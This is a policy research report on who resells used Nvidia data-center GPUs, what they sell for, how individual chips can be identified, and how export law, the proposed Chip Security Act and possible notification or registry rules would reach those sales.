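# Who resells used data-center GPUs, and which sales a notification rule would reach

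## Used data-center GPUs: what is sold, why and at what price

Data-center GPUs (graphics processing units), also called accelerators, are server processors built for AI and scientific computing. They train and run most large AI models. Nvidia, the dominant maker, released the A100 in 2020 and the H100 in 2022, followed by the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. The first buyers are mostly cloud companies, AI laboratories and large enterprises. When they no longer want the hardware, they can sell it on a secondary market of resellers, brokers and disposal firms.

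Governments have an interest in this market because US export rules restrict which countries and users may receive advanced chips, and a chip can be resold many times. One possible response is a notification rule, a legal duty to tell an authority that a covered chip has changed owner or location. How many sales such a rule would reach depends on who is selling and what record the sale leaves, and both depend partly on the hardware being sold.

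### Cards, modules, servers and racks

The simplest form is the add-in card, which plugs into a PCIe slot, the ordinary expansion slot of a server or workstation. Anyone with a suitable chassis and enough airflow can therefore run one.

An SXM module has no such connector. It bolts onto a baseboard, which usually holds eight modules and joins them through NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between chips. A Lenovo support page for an eight-GPU H100 server, for example, matches each GPU to one of eight numbered SXM sockets. The module is close to useless without the right baseboard, which depends on the chip generation and often on the server maker. Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), an article for the resale trade, warns that an A100 module from Nvidia's own DGX server has different requirements from one from an HPE Apollo 6500. Sellers who can't name the source machine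 take a discount of 10 to 15%, according to the same article, which gives an honest seller a modest commercial reason to keep provenance records even if no law requires them. The form of the module reduces its price more at the bottom of the market. *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026), a survey by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, cites a forum commenter who put loose A100 modules at $2,500 because most people have nothing to plug them into.

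Businesses mostly buy whole servers, called nodes, with eight GPUs each. Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) found in early transaction data that eight-GPU nodes sell about four times faster than single PCIe cards. A company adding capacity wants a complete machine, and a single card, though easier to use, still needs a host server. But Barkr, which sells valuations of loan collateral, estimates that a rack of GPU servers draws 50 to 120 kilowatts, which is too much for most ordinary server rooms.

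The newest form in which data-center GPUs are sold is the whole rack, such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, in which 72 GPUs work as one liquid-cooled system. The Russian trade-press writer MPAK (2026), in *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin*, observed that Nvidia has almost stopped making accelerators for separate sale and that new products are usually complete systems costing millions of dollars. If that continues, the used market in a few years will have fewer sales of loose chips and more of very large units, each with few possible buyers. The A100s and H100s now being resold are older and come in smaller units that a small trader can handle.

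### How to tell one unit from another

Every Nvidia GPU carries a printed serial number. It appears on a sticker with a bar code, which on a card can be read from the rear plate near the mounting bracket, though the position varies (NVIDIA, 2023). A customs officer or warehouse inspector can read it without powering on the GPU, but someone who wants to hide a chip's history can peel off the sticker or print a new one. Inspectors also have to open a closed server to see the modules inside.

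The board stores the serial number electronically too. On a running machine, nvidia-smi, a tool that comes with Nvidia's driver, prints it. An administrator can also get it from the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer inside the server for remote oversight, or through Redfish, a standard interface for querying such controllers. The software also shows a second identifier, the UUID, a long unique code that appears on no label. The nvidia-smi manual page hosted by Arch Linux lists the serial number, the UUID and the bus address as ways to pick out a GPU, but the bus address only describes the slot, so it can't be used to trace a chip. A readout that Lenovo published from a GB300 rack system shows the serial number and UUID along with a further device code and a part number. Dell's *How to identify a failed NVIDIA GPU (Slot) with Nvidia-SMI* tells technicians that they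 can use either the serial number or the UUID, but that the serial number is easier to search for.

A buyer can therefore ask for a list of serial numbers before paying, compare it with the labels on arrival, then power up the server and compare again. Introl's *Secondary GPU Markets*, a vendor's guide from December 2025, advises buyers to ask for the original purchase invoice as well, and Nvidia has a form for checking a unit's warranty status. Serial numbers are harder for a remote inspector to verify, because the owner controls the machine and can easily edit a text file that lists them.

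Newer chips close part of that gap. From the H100 onward, Nvidia builds a unique private cryptographic key into each GPU and issues a certificate for the matching public key. To check a chip, the inspector's software sends it a random number. The GPU returns a signed report containing that number, and the software tests the signature against Nvidia's certificate. Since the private key stays inside the chip, a copied label or a doctored file won't pass. The check needs a powered machine, suitable firmware and an operator who cooperates, and the A100 predates it. It also identifies only the chip, so to learn who owns it, an authority would need a database linking identifiers to owners, which is the idea behind proposals for a chip registry.

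### Why owners sell

Most of the supply comes from upgrades. Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI* names the largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, as the main source, as they replace older fleets with newer generations. Electricity is a large part of the reason. *AI Chip Lifespans*, a note by Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains that an operator with a fixed power supply compares chips by revenue per kilowatt. Once a new chip earns several times more from the same power, the operator has reason to replace the old one even if it works perfectly.

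Other sales follow from plans that went wrong. Introl lists failed startups, whose hardware can sell at distressed prices, with little known about its history. Philpot adds enterprises that close AI projects and Bitcoin miners deciding whether to leave the GPU business. Debt is a growing factor. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, borrowed $2.3 billion against its H100 fleet in 2023, and Barkr describes similar deals since then at Lambda and Crusoe. Such lenders have to consider selling the chips if the borrower stops paying.

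Some GPUs sold on the "used" market have never been used. Barkr reports that when Blackwell GPUs first appeared there in large numbers in early 2026, they came mainly from cancelled orders and reassigned short leases. IntuitionLabs found a December 2025 post offering three unopened H100 modules, still under the manufacturer's warranty, for $18,000 each. A notification rule for used chips would miss such sales unless it defined resale by a change of owner, whether or not the chip had been used.

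High prices were a further reason to sell in 2026. AI demand had made memory scarce, and *Your old GPU could be worth more than you think* (Peachey, 2026) linked the rising value of old GPUs in general to that shortage. For data-center GPUs, the link is plausible but less direct. Each contains a lot of expensive high-bandwidth memory, and Barkr finds that resale prices follow memory capacity more closely than computing speed. MPAK, citing the data firm Silicon Data, reported in September 2026 that the B200 was selling for 158% of its launch price about a year after release. At that price, an owner could have used the chips for a year and still sold them at a profit.

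The shortage may also keep some GPUs off the market, because a chip worth more to a buyer is usually worth more to its owner, who may prefer to keep renting it out. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports A100 contracts running into 2029, and those GPUs will presumably not be sold before then. High memory prices also make refurbishing more expensive, as Philpot notes, because many old servers need new memory and storage before resale. It is unclear whether the shortage brought more or fewer GPUs onto the market. Much of the advice to sell quickly comes from firms that handle the sales, so it deserves some suspicion. Harrison, writing for the disposal company HOBI in *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*, warns owners of a "90-day value cliff".

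### How many GPUs change hands

Nobody has published a reliable count of used data-center GPU sales. No public body collects one, and cloud companies' accounts group GPUs with other servers. Amazon, for example, disclosed that in 2024 it retired some servers ahead of schedule, but as IntuitionLabs points out, the filing doesn't show that they were GPUs or that anyone resold them.

The available figures are weak. Standard Mobile Company puts the flow at tens of thousands of high-end accelerators a quarter, and the resale value of GPUs displaced by upgrades in 2025 and 2026 at $4.2 billion, but gives no method for either number. The two are compatible, since 20,000 to 90,000 units a quarter for two years would imply between $6,000 and $26,000 each, but that is only weak evidence that either is right.

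Philpot estimates the future supply of used GPUs from current purchases. He divides more than $300 billion of yearly hyperscaler spending on GPUs by an average price of $35,000, which gives over eight million GPUs a year, and expects today's purchases to reach the secondary market in 2028 to 2030. The result is surely too high. Introl uses a similar figure for the hyperscalers' total capital spending, which also pays for buildings, power and networks. Some GPUs will also break before anyone can resell them. Meta recorded 148 GPU failures among 16,384 H100s in 54 days of training, which works out to about 6% a year (Philpot gives 9%).

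Marketplace evidence shows only that some buyers want large lots. When the marketplace Compute Exchange began trading used GPUs in July 2026, it described requests for hundreds to tens of thousands of units, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). Requests aren't sales, and the same buyer may be asking in several places. Without a total for resales, no one can calculate what share a given rule would capture, so we can only ask which kinds of seller it would cover.

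### What an A100 or H100 cost in 2026

Published prices for the same chip differ several-fold, and nearly everyone who publishes them earns money from the trade. Philpot is marketing director at Luxor, which sells GPU hardware and publishes the price index behind Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index*. Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware* is the front page of a marketplace. The table gives prices per GPU, with server prices divided by eight.

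| Source | Date | A100 | H100 | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Mobile Company | Early 2026 | $2,800–4,500 (80 GB module) | $12,000–18,000 (module) | "Secondary market" price, no method |
| Philpot | Early 2026 | $7,800 (40 GB, refurbished) to $18,900 (80 GB card) | $18,750–22,500 (in a used server) | A100: listings. H100: stated trading range |
| Barkr | April 2026 | $10,000–15,000 | $25,000–30,000 | Listings mixed with private transaction data |
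| Compute Exchange, in IntuitionLabs | Third quarter 2026 | $7,000–9,500 (80 GB) | $16,000–20,000 (card); $22,000–27,000 (module) | Supplier quotes and broker data |
| Forum posts, in IntuitionLabs | August 2026 | $2,000–4,000 | None | Users' remarks |
| Stoa | 2026 | $9,490 (80 GB) | $25,860 (module) | Displayed level, condition not given |
| Hashrate Index | Undated | None | $30,750 (refurbished server); $40,555 (new server) | Median asking price |
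| Harrison | Undated | None | $15,000–20,000 | "Reported", no source |

Whether GPUs are sold as single cards or as modules on a baseboard explains much of the spread in prices. Philpot mentions a used baseboard with eight A100s, listed on eBay for about $14,500. That is roughly $1,800 per GPU, a tenth of the asking price for the most expensive single card. A reporting threshold set in dollars, say at $15,000 per sale, would therefore cover the sale of that card but not the sale of all eight modules.

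Condition also affects price. "Used" normally means as-is, while "refurbished" means that someone has tested the unit and may have added a warranty. Philpot puts the difference for H100s at 15 to 25 percentage points. Luxor's figures are further apart, at $150,000 to $180,000 for used H100 servers and a median of $246,000 for refurbished ones, though the dates and methods differ. A new H100 baseboard, without the server, was offered for $179,000.

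The size of the gap between what sellers ask for used GPUs and what buyers pay is unknown. Hashrate Index says its figures are asking prices and include no closed deals. IntuitionLabs tried to retrieve eBay's completed sales but could not, and it warns against drawing market-wide conclusions from its survey. Barkr is the only publisher in the table that claims to have transaction data for the chips, and it blends them with listings. In the rental market, the median advertised H100 rate in mid-October 2026 was $3.53 an hour, while an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If the same ratio held for hardware sales, asking prices would be nearly 30% above paid ones, but this is an analogy between two different markets.

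Even after all these adjustments, the A100 figures conflict. Barkr's price for a used A100, $10,000 to $15,000, is the same as Standard Mobile Company's original list price for a new 80 GB module. The resale percentages also disagree. *Selling AI GPUs*, published by Big Data Supply, a reseller looking for stock, claims that used A100s keep 60 to 80% of their purchase price. Introl gives the same range for enterprise GPUs in general, so it may be a rule of thumb that sellers repeat. The Silicon Data figures that MPAK reported put the A100 at about 25% of its launch price and the H100 at somewhat more than half. It is unclear what launch price the A100 percentage is based on, since Introl lists a new 80 GB A100 at over $25,000, twice the midpoint of Standard Mobile Company's range.

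No independent public series of completed sales exists. Silicon Data sells pricing data, but its founder, Carmen Li, has also been chief executive of Compute Exchange, a marketplace, since October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE. A cautious estimate from the available evidence is that, in mid-2026, a used H100 module in a working server sells for around $20,000 to $25,000, a tested 80 GB A100 for perhaps $7,000 to $10,000, and a loose A100 module of uncertain origin for a fraction of that. These estimates exclude China, where A100 servers fetch up to $82,000, according to James (2026) in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*.

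### Will resale values hold?

The Princeton note is the most careful argument that they won't. Kshirsagar wrote it in answer to Nvidia, which cites the secondary market to defend long accounting lives for its chips. Nvidia argues that a chip that once trained leading models moves on to running finished ones and later to simpler batch work. Kshirsagar accepts this logic and asks what conditions it would need to support a working life of five or six years.

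A healthy resale market would need enough buyers. Nvidia's data-center revenue had passed $115 billion a year, while the customers for older chips were a far smaller group, most of whom rent computing and have nowhere to put a server. Each wave of old chips would also have to be sold before the next arrived, and Nvidia now releases a new generation about every year. Kshirsagar compares this with Tesla's price cuts, after which used Teslas lost 25 to 30% of their value a year. Nvidia hasn't cut prices, but a much better new chip at a similar price also lowers the value of the old one. Rental rates should also show healthy demand, but they had fallen from over $8 an hour for an H100 to $2.10 on December 17, 2025, with the A100 at $1.35, which he reads as little more than running costs.

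Philpot reports that the investor Michael Burry estimates the industry will understate depreciation in company accounts by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

H100 rents in 2026 contradicted the rental part of this argument. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* recounts that observers had expected a steep, lasting fall, but rents recovered and all new capacity until August or September was already booked. By early September, the trading platform Ornn put the H100's rent at $3.28 an hour, up 22% in a month. The Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) contrasted this rise with Burry's prediction. The October transaction figure of $2.74 was lower, but it comes from a different index and is still well above December's level. Resale forecasts from within the trade also did badly. In April, Standard Mobile Company expected the H100 to fall to 35 to 40% of its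 list price by the last quarter of the year, but in September it was still above 50%, according to Silicon Data's figures.

Barkr argues that rents are a poor guide to resale values. Its resale index reached a record 118.2 in March 2026 (July 2024 is 100), while H100 rents were 60 to 70% below their peak. In its view, rents respond to current spare capacity, while resale prices respond to the cost of replacing the GPU. The argument has some merit, but Barkr's customers lend against GPUs and have an interest in stable collateral values. Barkr's report also says that a GPU loses 30 to 40% of its list price in its first year, and that export controls reduce the number of lawful buyers in a forced sale by excluding China.

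Philpot cites Microsoft's Azure cloud, which kept some GPU types in service for seven years or more, as evidence that GPUs have long lives. This shows that old chips stay useful, but it is weaker evidence about resale, because a chip that its first owner keeps for seven years is old by the time it can be resold.

Kshirsagar's point about supply is harder to dismiss because it hasn't been tested yet. Prices held in 2026, but new chips were scarce and most recently bought hardware had not yet come up for resale. Prices could still fall as Kshirsagar describes if the hardware bought in 2025 and 2026 reaches the resale market at the end of the decade, on Philpot's schedule, and new chips are plentiful by then.

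## What sellers must report now, and what has been proposed

US export law regulates where a chip goes and who uses it. It barely regulates who owns the chip while it stays in the United States, so sellers make most domestic sales of used GPUs without notifying the government. Members of Congress and researchers have proposed changes ranging from a narrow requirement for exporters to a registry that tracks every chip from the factory.

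### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, a shipment out of the United States is an export, and a shipment from one foreign country to another is a re-export. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country. The sale of a server by one company in Singapore to another can therefore be regulated even if the server isn't moved.

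Whether a sale needs a license depends on the chip, the destination and the user. BIS's October 2023 rule assesses chips by total processing performance, which is speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The main threshold is 4,800. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992, just above the threshold. An H100 scores more than three times as much. The formula doesn't include age or condition, so a worn A100 from 2020 has the same status as a new one. Resale doesn't remove the controls either, since American hardware stays under the regulations wherever it is and however often it changes hands.

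A seller normally needs no license and files no report for a sale between two parties inside the United States, whatever the number of GPUs, because the sale is not an export, a re-export or an in-country transfer. That changes if the sale is the first step of an export. For instance, a foreign buyer might send a freight forwarder to collect servers from a warehouse in Nevada. The American seller then counts as the exporter and must obtain any license the shipment needs, unless the buyer has accepted in writing the responsibility for licensing.

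The regulations also forbid anyone to sell, buy, finance, store or transport an item knowing that an export violation involving it has happened or is about to happen. This can make a domestic sale illegal, but it doesn't require anyone to report. A broker who suspects a buyer of smuggling can refuse the deal and say nothing, and the buyer can try another broker. BIS accepts tips and treats companies more leniently if they disclose their own violations, but tips and disclosures are both voluntary.

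### What a seller has to know, check and keep

The regulations define "knowledge" broadly, to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A company therefore can't protect itself by telling its sales staff not to ask questions.

The regulations list "red flags" that should prompt such questions. For example, a buyer may be reluctant to discuss the end use, offer cash for a purchase that companies normally finance, name a freight forwarder as the final destination, or evade questions about whether the goods will stay in the country. In May 2025 BIS published further guidance for advanced chips. One of its warning signs is a data center whose operator can't show that it has the power and cooling to run the hardware.

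A seller who sees a red flag has to resolve it before going ahead with the sale. If there are no red flags, the seller may generally rely on what the buyer says. This standard fits the used trade poorly, because many buyers are brokers who may not know who the end user will be.

The parties to an export must also keep their documents for five years, including those on any later re-export, transfer or diversion they know of. Exporters file shipping data electronically, and for licensed goods they must do so whatever the value. The filing identifies the parties, the goods and the destination. It has a field for a used car's identification number but not for a GPU's serial number.

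A seller with only domestic sales has neither duty. It will usually keep invoices for tax and accounting, but export law doesn't require them to list serial numbers, so even an investigator with full access to the seller's records may be unable to tell which chips went to which buyer.

### Who is liable after a resale

Suppose a cloud company in Texas sells 64 H100s to a broker in Ohio. The broker sells them to a firm in California, which exports them to Southeast Asia, and the customer there sends them on to China without the required license.

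Neither the Texas company nor the Ohio broker has broken an export rule if it had no reason to expect any of this, though investigators would look harder at what the broker had seen because it dealt directly with the exporter. The California firm is responsible for its own export, so it had to get a license if the shipment needed one and tell BIS the truth. The foreign customer has violated US law by re-exporting the chips, but American prosecutors may have trouble enforcing that law against a company abroad. Liability depends on what each party did and knew, so the original owner isn't automatically liable.

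BIS may impose a civil penalty for an unlicensed export even if the exporter was not at fault. The maximum is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. At $22,000 a chip, the lot in this example would be worth $1.4 million and the maximum penalty would be about $2.8 million. Only willful violations are crimes, and they carry up to 20 years in prison.

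Companies with a US license to export, re-export or transfer controlled chips must also notify BIS in writing when a material fact changes, and the statements in their license application remain in effect after the license is granted. This requirement is the closest thing in present law to a notification rule for data-center GPUs. It probably does not cover a diversion by a third owner several years after delivery, because the applicant described only its own transaction.

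BIS also has some experience with advance notice through an exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which it created in October 2023. Exporters of certain less restricted chips tell the agency 25 days before shipping them to China, and BIS can object. The exception doesn't cover the A100 or H100.

### The Chip Security Act

The *Chip Security Act*, proposed by Representative Bill Huizenga in May 2025, would create a reporting duty for license holders. Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require anyone with "a license or other authorization" for a covered chip to report promptly to BIS if they obtained credible information that the chip was somewhere other than the location in the application, that it was with a different user, or that someone had tampered with it or tried to.

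Only diversion triggers a report, so an ordinary sale does not. The license holder also has to report only what it finds out. The holder will often be the manufacturer, server maker or distributor responsible for the first export, which has little reason to hear about the customer selling the machine four years later. Where a destination needs no license, there is no application to compare the chip's location against.

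The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The vote was 42–0 (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). The new reporting clause, reproduced in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), has a different trigger. Someone would have to tell BIS whenever a "chip security mechanism" fails to confirm that a chip has not gone illegally to a "destination of concern". The term "chip security mechanisms" covers on-site audits, signed company statements that all chips are accounted for, and electronic location checks.

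On June 28, 2026, Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the annual defense bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). This version keeps the committee's trigger but makes the report optional.

| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Holders of a license or other authorization | The reporting clause names nobody | Left to the Commerce Department's rule |
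| Trigger | Credible information of a wrong location, wrong user or tampering | A mechanism fails to rule out illegal diversion to a destination of concern, or there is evidence of tampering | Same as March 2026 |
| Must the rule include a report? | Yes | Yes | No, it "may include" one |
| Deadline for the rule | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Federal record of chips and end users | Optional | Optional | Optional |

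Changing the trigger would remove some reports and add others. If the owner of a licensed server in Malaysia sold it to another Malaysian company, the 2025 bill would require a license holder who learned of the sale to report it, because the chip would have a new user. Under the 2026 texts, the sale wouldn't have to be reported as long as the audit, statement or location check still showed that the chip had not gone to a destination of concern. Those destinations include countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, and any others that Commerce adds. If the server disappeared, the 2025 bill might produce no report, since nobody would have credible information. Under the 2026 texts, the failed check would have to be reported once the responsible party had had reasonable time to investigate or repair the mechanism.

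The 2026 trigger could therefore catch some resales by accident, because a GPU that sits unplugged in a broker's warehouse for two months can't respond to a location check. The June amendment would also let a company vouch for its own chips if it is headquartered in the US or Commerce considers it reliable. A US company would have to certify that it continuously controls the chips' operation, repair and disposal. An owner relying on that option could hardly sell a server and keep vouching for it.

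The optional federal record could come closer to sale reporting than the reporting clause does. The 2025 bill would let Commerce demand information for the record only from license holders. The June amendment would extend this to anyone involved in the design, manufacture, sale, distribution or export of a covered chip on its way to a foreign country, so a reseller who ships used H100s abroad could have to identify the end user. The amendment expressly does not direct Commerce to apply its requirements to chips in the United States, including used chips resold there, but Commerce would keep whatever other powers it has.

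Rehman wants the record to be compulsory and criticizes the longer deadlines. She notes that the committee text allows two years to assess stronger mechanisms and two more for Commerce to require them, so improvements might take four years. She says she has no legal training, but the bills clearly state the deadlines she compares. Her explanation that industry pressure lengthened them is a guess.

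As of December 5, 2026, the Act had not become law. The House passed its defense bill on July 22 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026), but it is unclear whether the bill included Huizenga's amendment. Chow reported in July that the Act and two other export-control bills were headed for the Senate's version (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Roll Call reported that by September the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee had agreed to include Senator Tom Cotton's version of the Act.

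The last approval came on December 3 from Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) also reports this, citing Politico. The measures gained momentum because of smuggling. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to Scott's committee on December 3 that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

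Faisal, citing Bloomberg, wrote on December 4 that the final text could appear within days. It could include any or none of these reporting duties. Roll Call describes Cotton's bill as requiring exporters to report diversion or tampering, which resembles the May 2025 duty. Faisal's summary mentions only location tracking or inventory monitoring.

### Broader proposals

No version of the Act would require anyone to report an ordinary sale to the government. Several researchers have proposed rules that would. In 2024 Convergence Analysis, an AI policy research group, proposed that owners register advanced chips and report transfers. The same year, Sastry and others proposed in a paper on computing power and AI governance that chip producers, sellers and resellers report transfers. The researchers want to stop smugglers, but also to let governments know who holds large amounts of computing power.

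*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls for notice of every resale and also for verified decommissioning, meaning proof that a discarded chip can no longer work. Without that proof, an owner could report a batch of GPUs as scrapped and then sell them without anyone looking for them. In 2026 Avellar and Grunewald suggested that BIS itself run a chip registry.

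A registry of this kind can also require the buyer to confirm each transfer. Until the buyer does, the seller remains the recorded owner and is responsible for the chip. California has a similar arrangement for cars. The seller has five days to notify the state of a sale, and the buyer has ten to apply for a new title. Sellers have a good reason to file the notice because it protects them against liability for what happens to the car afterwards.

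### Five designs for a notification rule

These proposals reduce to five designs. The license-holder duty follows the 2025 bill. For the others, this report supplies details that the proposals leave out, so a real statute could differ.

| Design | Who reports | Trigger | Content of the report | Size threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License-holder reporting | Companies with an export authorization | Credible information of a wrong location, wrong user or tampering | The chip concerned and what the holder has learned | None, beyond the chip's performance |
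| Dealer reporting | Businesses that regularly trade in covered GPUs | Each purchase or sale | Serial numbers, both parties, date and delivery address | A yearly volume above which a trader counts as a dealer |
| Reporting by every seller | Any owner who sells, including a one-off seller | Each change of ownership | Same as for dealers | Possibly a minimum number of GPUs |
| Confirmation by both sides | Seller and buyer | Each change of ownership; the entry stays open until the buyer confirms | Matching reports from both parties | Same as for every seller |
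| Registry from the factory | The maker, then each later owner | Manufacture, sale, relocation and destruction | Identifier, owner and, in some versions, location | None, because exempt transfers would leave gaps |

The reach of a dealer-reporting rule depends on how it defines a dealer. US firearms law has the same problem, since it makes licensed gun dealers keep records of their sales but doesn't require a license for a private owner who occasionally sells a gun. A GPU rule could define a dealer by how many chips a company trades in a year or by whether it buys them to resell. The first test would include a cloud company that sells 10,000 of its own GPUs in a single upgrade, though few people would call it a dealer, and the second would exclude it. The proposal by Sastry and others covers "sellers" as well as resellers, so it could be read as requiring reports from dealers only or from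 every seller.

A rule for every seller avoids that question, but it has to reach companies that may sell GPUs only once and have never heard of BIS. It also relies on the seller's account alone, so a report that names an invented buyer looks like any other until someone checks it. Requiring both sides to confirm the sale makes this harder, because the seller needs a real company, or at least a convincing shell, to accept the chips on record. It also lets honest buyers check whether a seller is the registered owner before they pay.

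In those three designs, the first report on a chip may come years after its manufacture, and the authority has to trust the seller's claim to own it. If a registry starts at the factory, the authority can check every later claim against the maker's original entry. The chip's serial number and, from the H100 on, its built-in key could support that entry. But the registry would omit the millions of GPUs sold before it opened unless their present owners had to enrol them. If it began with only new chips, it would miss most of the used market for its first several years.

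Counting GPUs avoids the odd results of a dollar threshold. A minimum of eight would cover a standard server and exempt a researcher who sells a single card. But the owner of 64 GPUs could stay below the minimum by selling them in ten smaller lots, unless the rule added up each seller's transactions over a period such as a year.

### Objections about privacy and cost

A record of transfers would show which companies are expanding, which are selling hardware because they need cash, and, if it includes locations, where to find millions of dollars' worth of chips. Competitors, thieves and foreign intelligence services would all have a use for this information.

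Few private individuals own a data-center GPU, so the confidential information in sellers' reports would be mostly commercial. Sastry and others recommend exempting small-scale computing from such regulation and using privacy-preserving methods for the rest. Sellers' reports could also omit the price and the intended use, which are not needed to trace a chip. Huizenga's June amendment applies the confidentiality section of existing export law, which shields much of what companies submit from public-records requests. The amendment also directs Commerce to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it designs stronger mechanisms, and to allow flexibility where foreign privacy or data-localization laws conflict with the rule.

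None of that protects a central database from hackers. Sellers could instead keep the records, and BIS could request them when it finds a suspicious chip, which is roughly how American authorities trace guns. There would be no single database to steal, but tracing would be slower, and it would fail if a seller had gone out of business or lost the file.

Industry groups have objected more to the appearance of government control. In a September 2026 letter quoted by Roll Call, groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council told Congress that Cotton's bill would reinforce "the perception that U.S. products and services cannot be trusted". The council's members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google. Their worry is reasonable for chips that report their location to an American server from another country, but much weaker for a rule that has US companies tell a US agency when they sell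 hardware to other US companies.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, Nvidia didn't respond to the outlet, and Foster wants the bill to pass, so his word alone is weak evidence. Nvidia's own conduct also suggests that tracking is feasible. According to Faisal, the company announced on November 30 that specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government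 audits.

A notice of sale needs only a list of serial numbers, not technology of this kind. Nobody has published a serious cost estimate, so the figures here are rough. Standard Mobile Company's weakly supported figure might imply that 20,000 to 90,000 used GPUs change hands each quarter. If they all sold as eight-GPU servers, with one report per server, sellers would file about 2,500 to 11,000 reports a quarter. An hour of office work at $100 per report would add less than 0.1% to the price of a $150,000 server but over 3% to the price of a single $3,000 A100, which is a fair argument for a minimum lot size.

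Paperwork would probably burden sellers less than having to work out whether the rule applies to them, since an honest mistake could bring a penalty far larger than the profit on the sale. A mandatory waiting period would be worse for a company that needs cash this week. The June amendment requires Commerce to analyze costs, consult the public and consider whether foreign chips are becoming more competitive. Commerce could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. But the amendment also carries over a provision of export law that exempts such rules from most ordinary court review, so a reseller who thought the final rule unworkable would have little chance of overturning it.

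## IT asset disposition firms

A company retiring a few hundred servers rarely wants to find buyers itself, so it may hire an IT asset disposition (ITAD) firm to remove the equipment, wipe and test it, and then resell or recycle it. ITAD firms keep more records than most sellers of used GPUs because their customers want proof that no data leaked and that nothing was dumped illegally. Their existing records are therefore the most likely to be useful for a notification rule.

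### One disposal from inventory to settlement

Suppose a software company in Virginia retires four H100 servers, containing 32 GPUs in total, and starts by listing what it has. On its sales page, *Sell Your Used NVIDIA GPUs For Top Dollar*, the small US buyback firm exIT Technologies asks for models, memory sizes, quantities, serial numbers, location and history, including repairs and any use in crypto mining. It doesn't insist on a spreadsheet. In *Your GPU Infrastructure Has More Residual Value Than You Think*, its Danish competitor EPOKA mentions only model, configuration, quantity and condition. A company's asset register often treats a server as one item, so even a list with serial numbers may have only four serial numbers on it, although a trader can later sell the 32 modules inside separately.

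exIT and EPOKA both send a quote within two or three business days, and neither needs a serial number to prepare it. exIT keeps its offer open for a week, and EPOKA prices each item.

If the owner accepts, exIT's staff take the servers out of the racks, secure the modules, remove the NVLink hardware, write down serial numbers and load the pallets. The list of serial numbers may be the first record that covers the GPUs themselves. If the owner ships the machines instead, the firm doesn't make this list until they reach its warehouse. The carrier's bill of lading normally gives the number of pallets and their weight, and the ITAD firm adds a chain-of-custody form. To notice that a module disappeared on the way, someone has to compare the list made at removal with the warehouse count.

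The best-known document in the trade is the data-erasure certificate. Both firms issue one after wiping equipment under guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but they disagree about what needs wiping. exIT treats GPUs as normally holding no data, so its certificates cover the server's storage drives. It also removes security keys from the management controllers. EPOKA warns that model weights can persist in system memory as well as storage, and promises a certificate with serial numbers for every device it processes. exIT is closer to right about the GPU, because its main memory loses its contents when the power goes off. An owner's erasure certificates could therefore be complete and still list no GPUs.

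EPOKA issues a "Certificate of Destruction", a standard term in the trade that can confuse outsiders. It means that the firm has destroyed the data, but the hardware may be on its way to a new owner. An authority that accepted the certificate as proof that a GPU no longer existed could remove a working chip from its records, so the proposals for verified decommissioning would need different evidence.

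exIT then tests each GPU by powering it up, measuring the speed of its connection, stressing its memory, checking temperatures and fans, and recording the firmware version. Software can read the serial number during the test, so a test log can link the result to one chip more reliably than a sticker can. After testing, the firm grades the hardware by condition.

The firms ship working GPUs with an invoice and a packing list, and a buyer who wants a warranty will probably ask for serial numbers on one of these documents. Hardware with no buyer goes to a recycler. EPOKA strips out usable parts and then gives the owner a recycling manifest. exIT promises "documented downstream reporting" for equipment it can't resell, but makes no such promise for equipment it resells.

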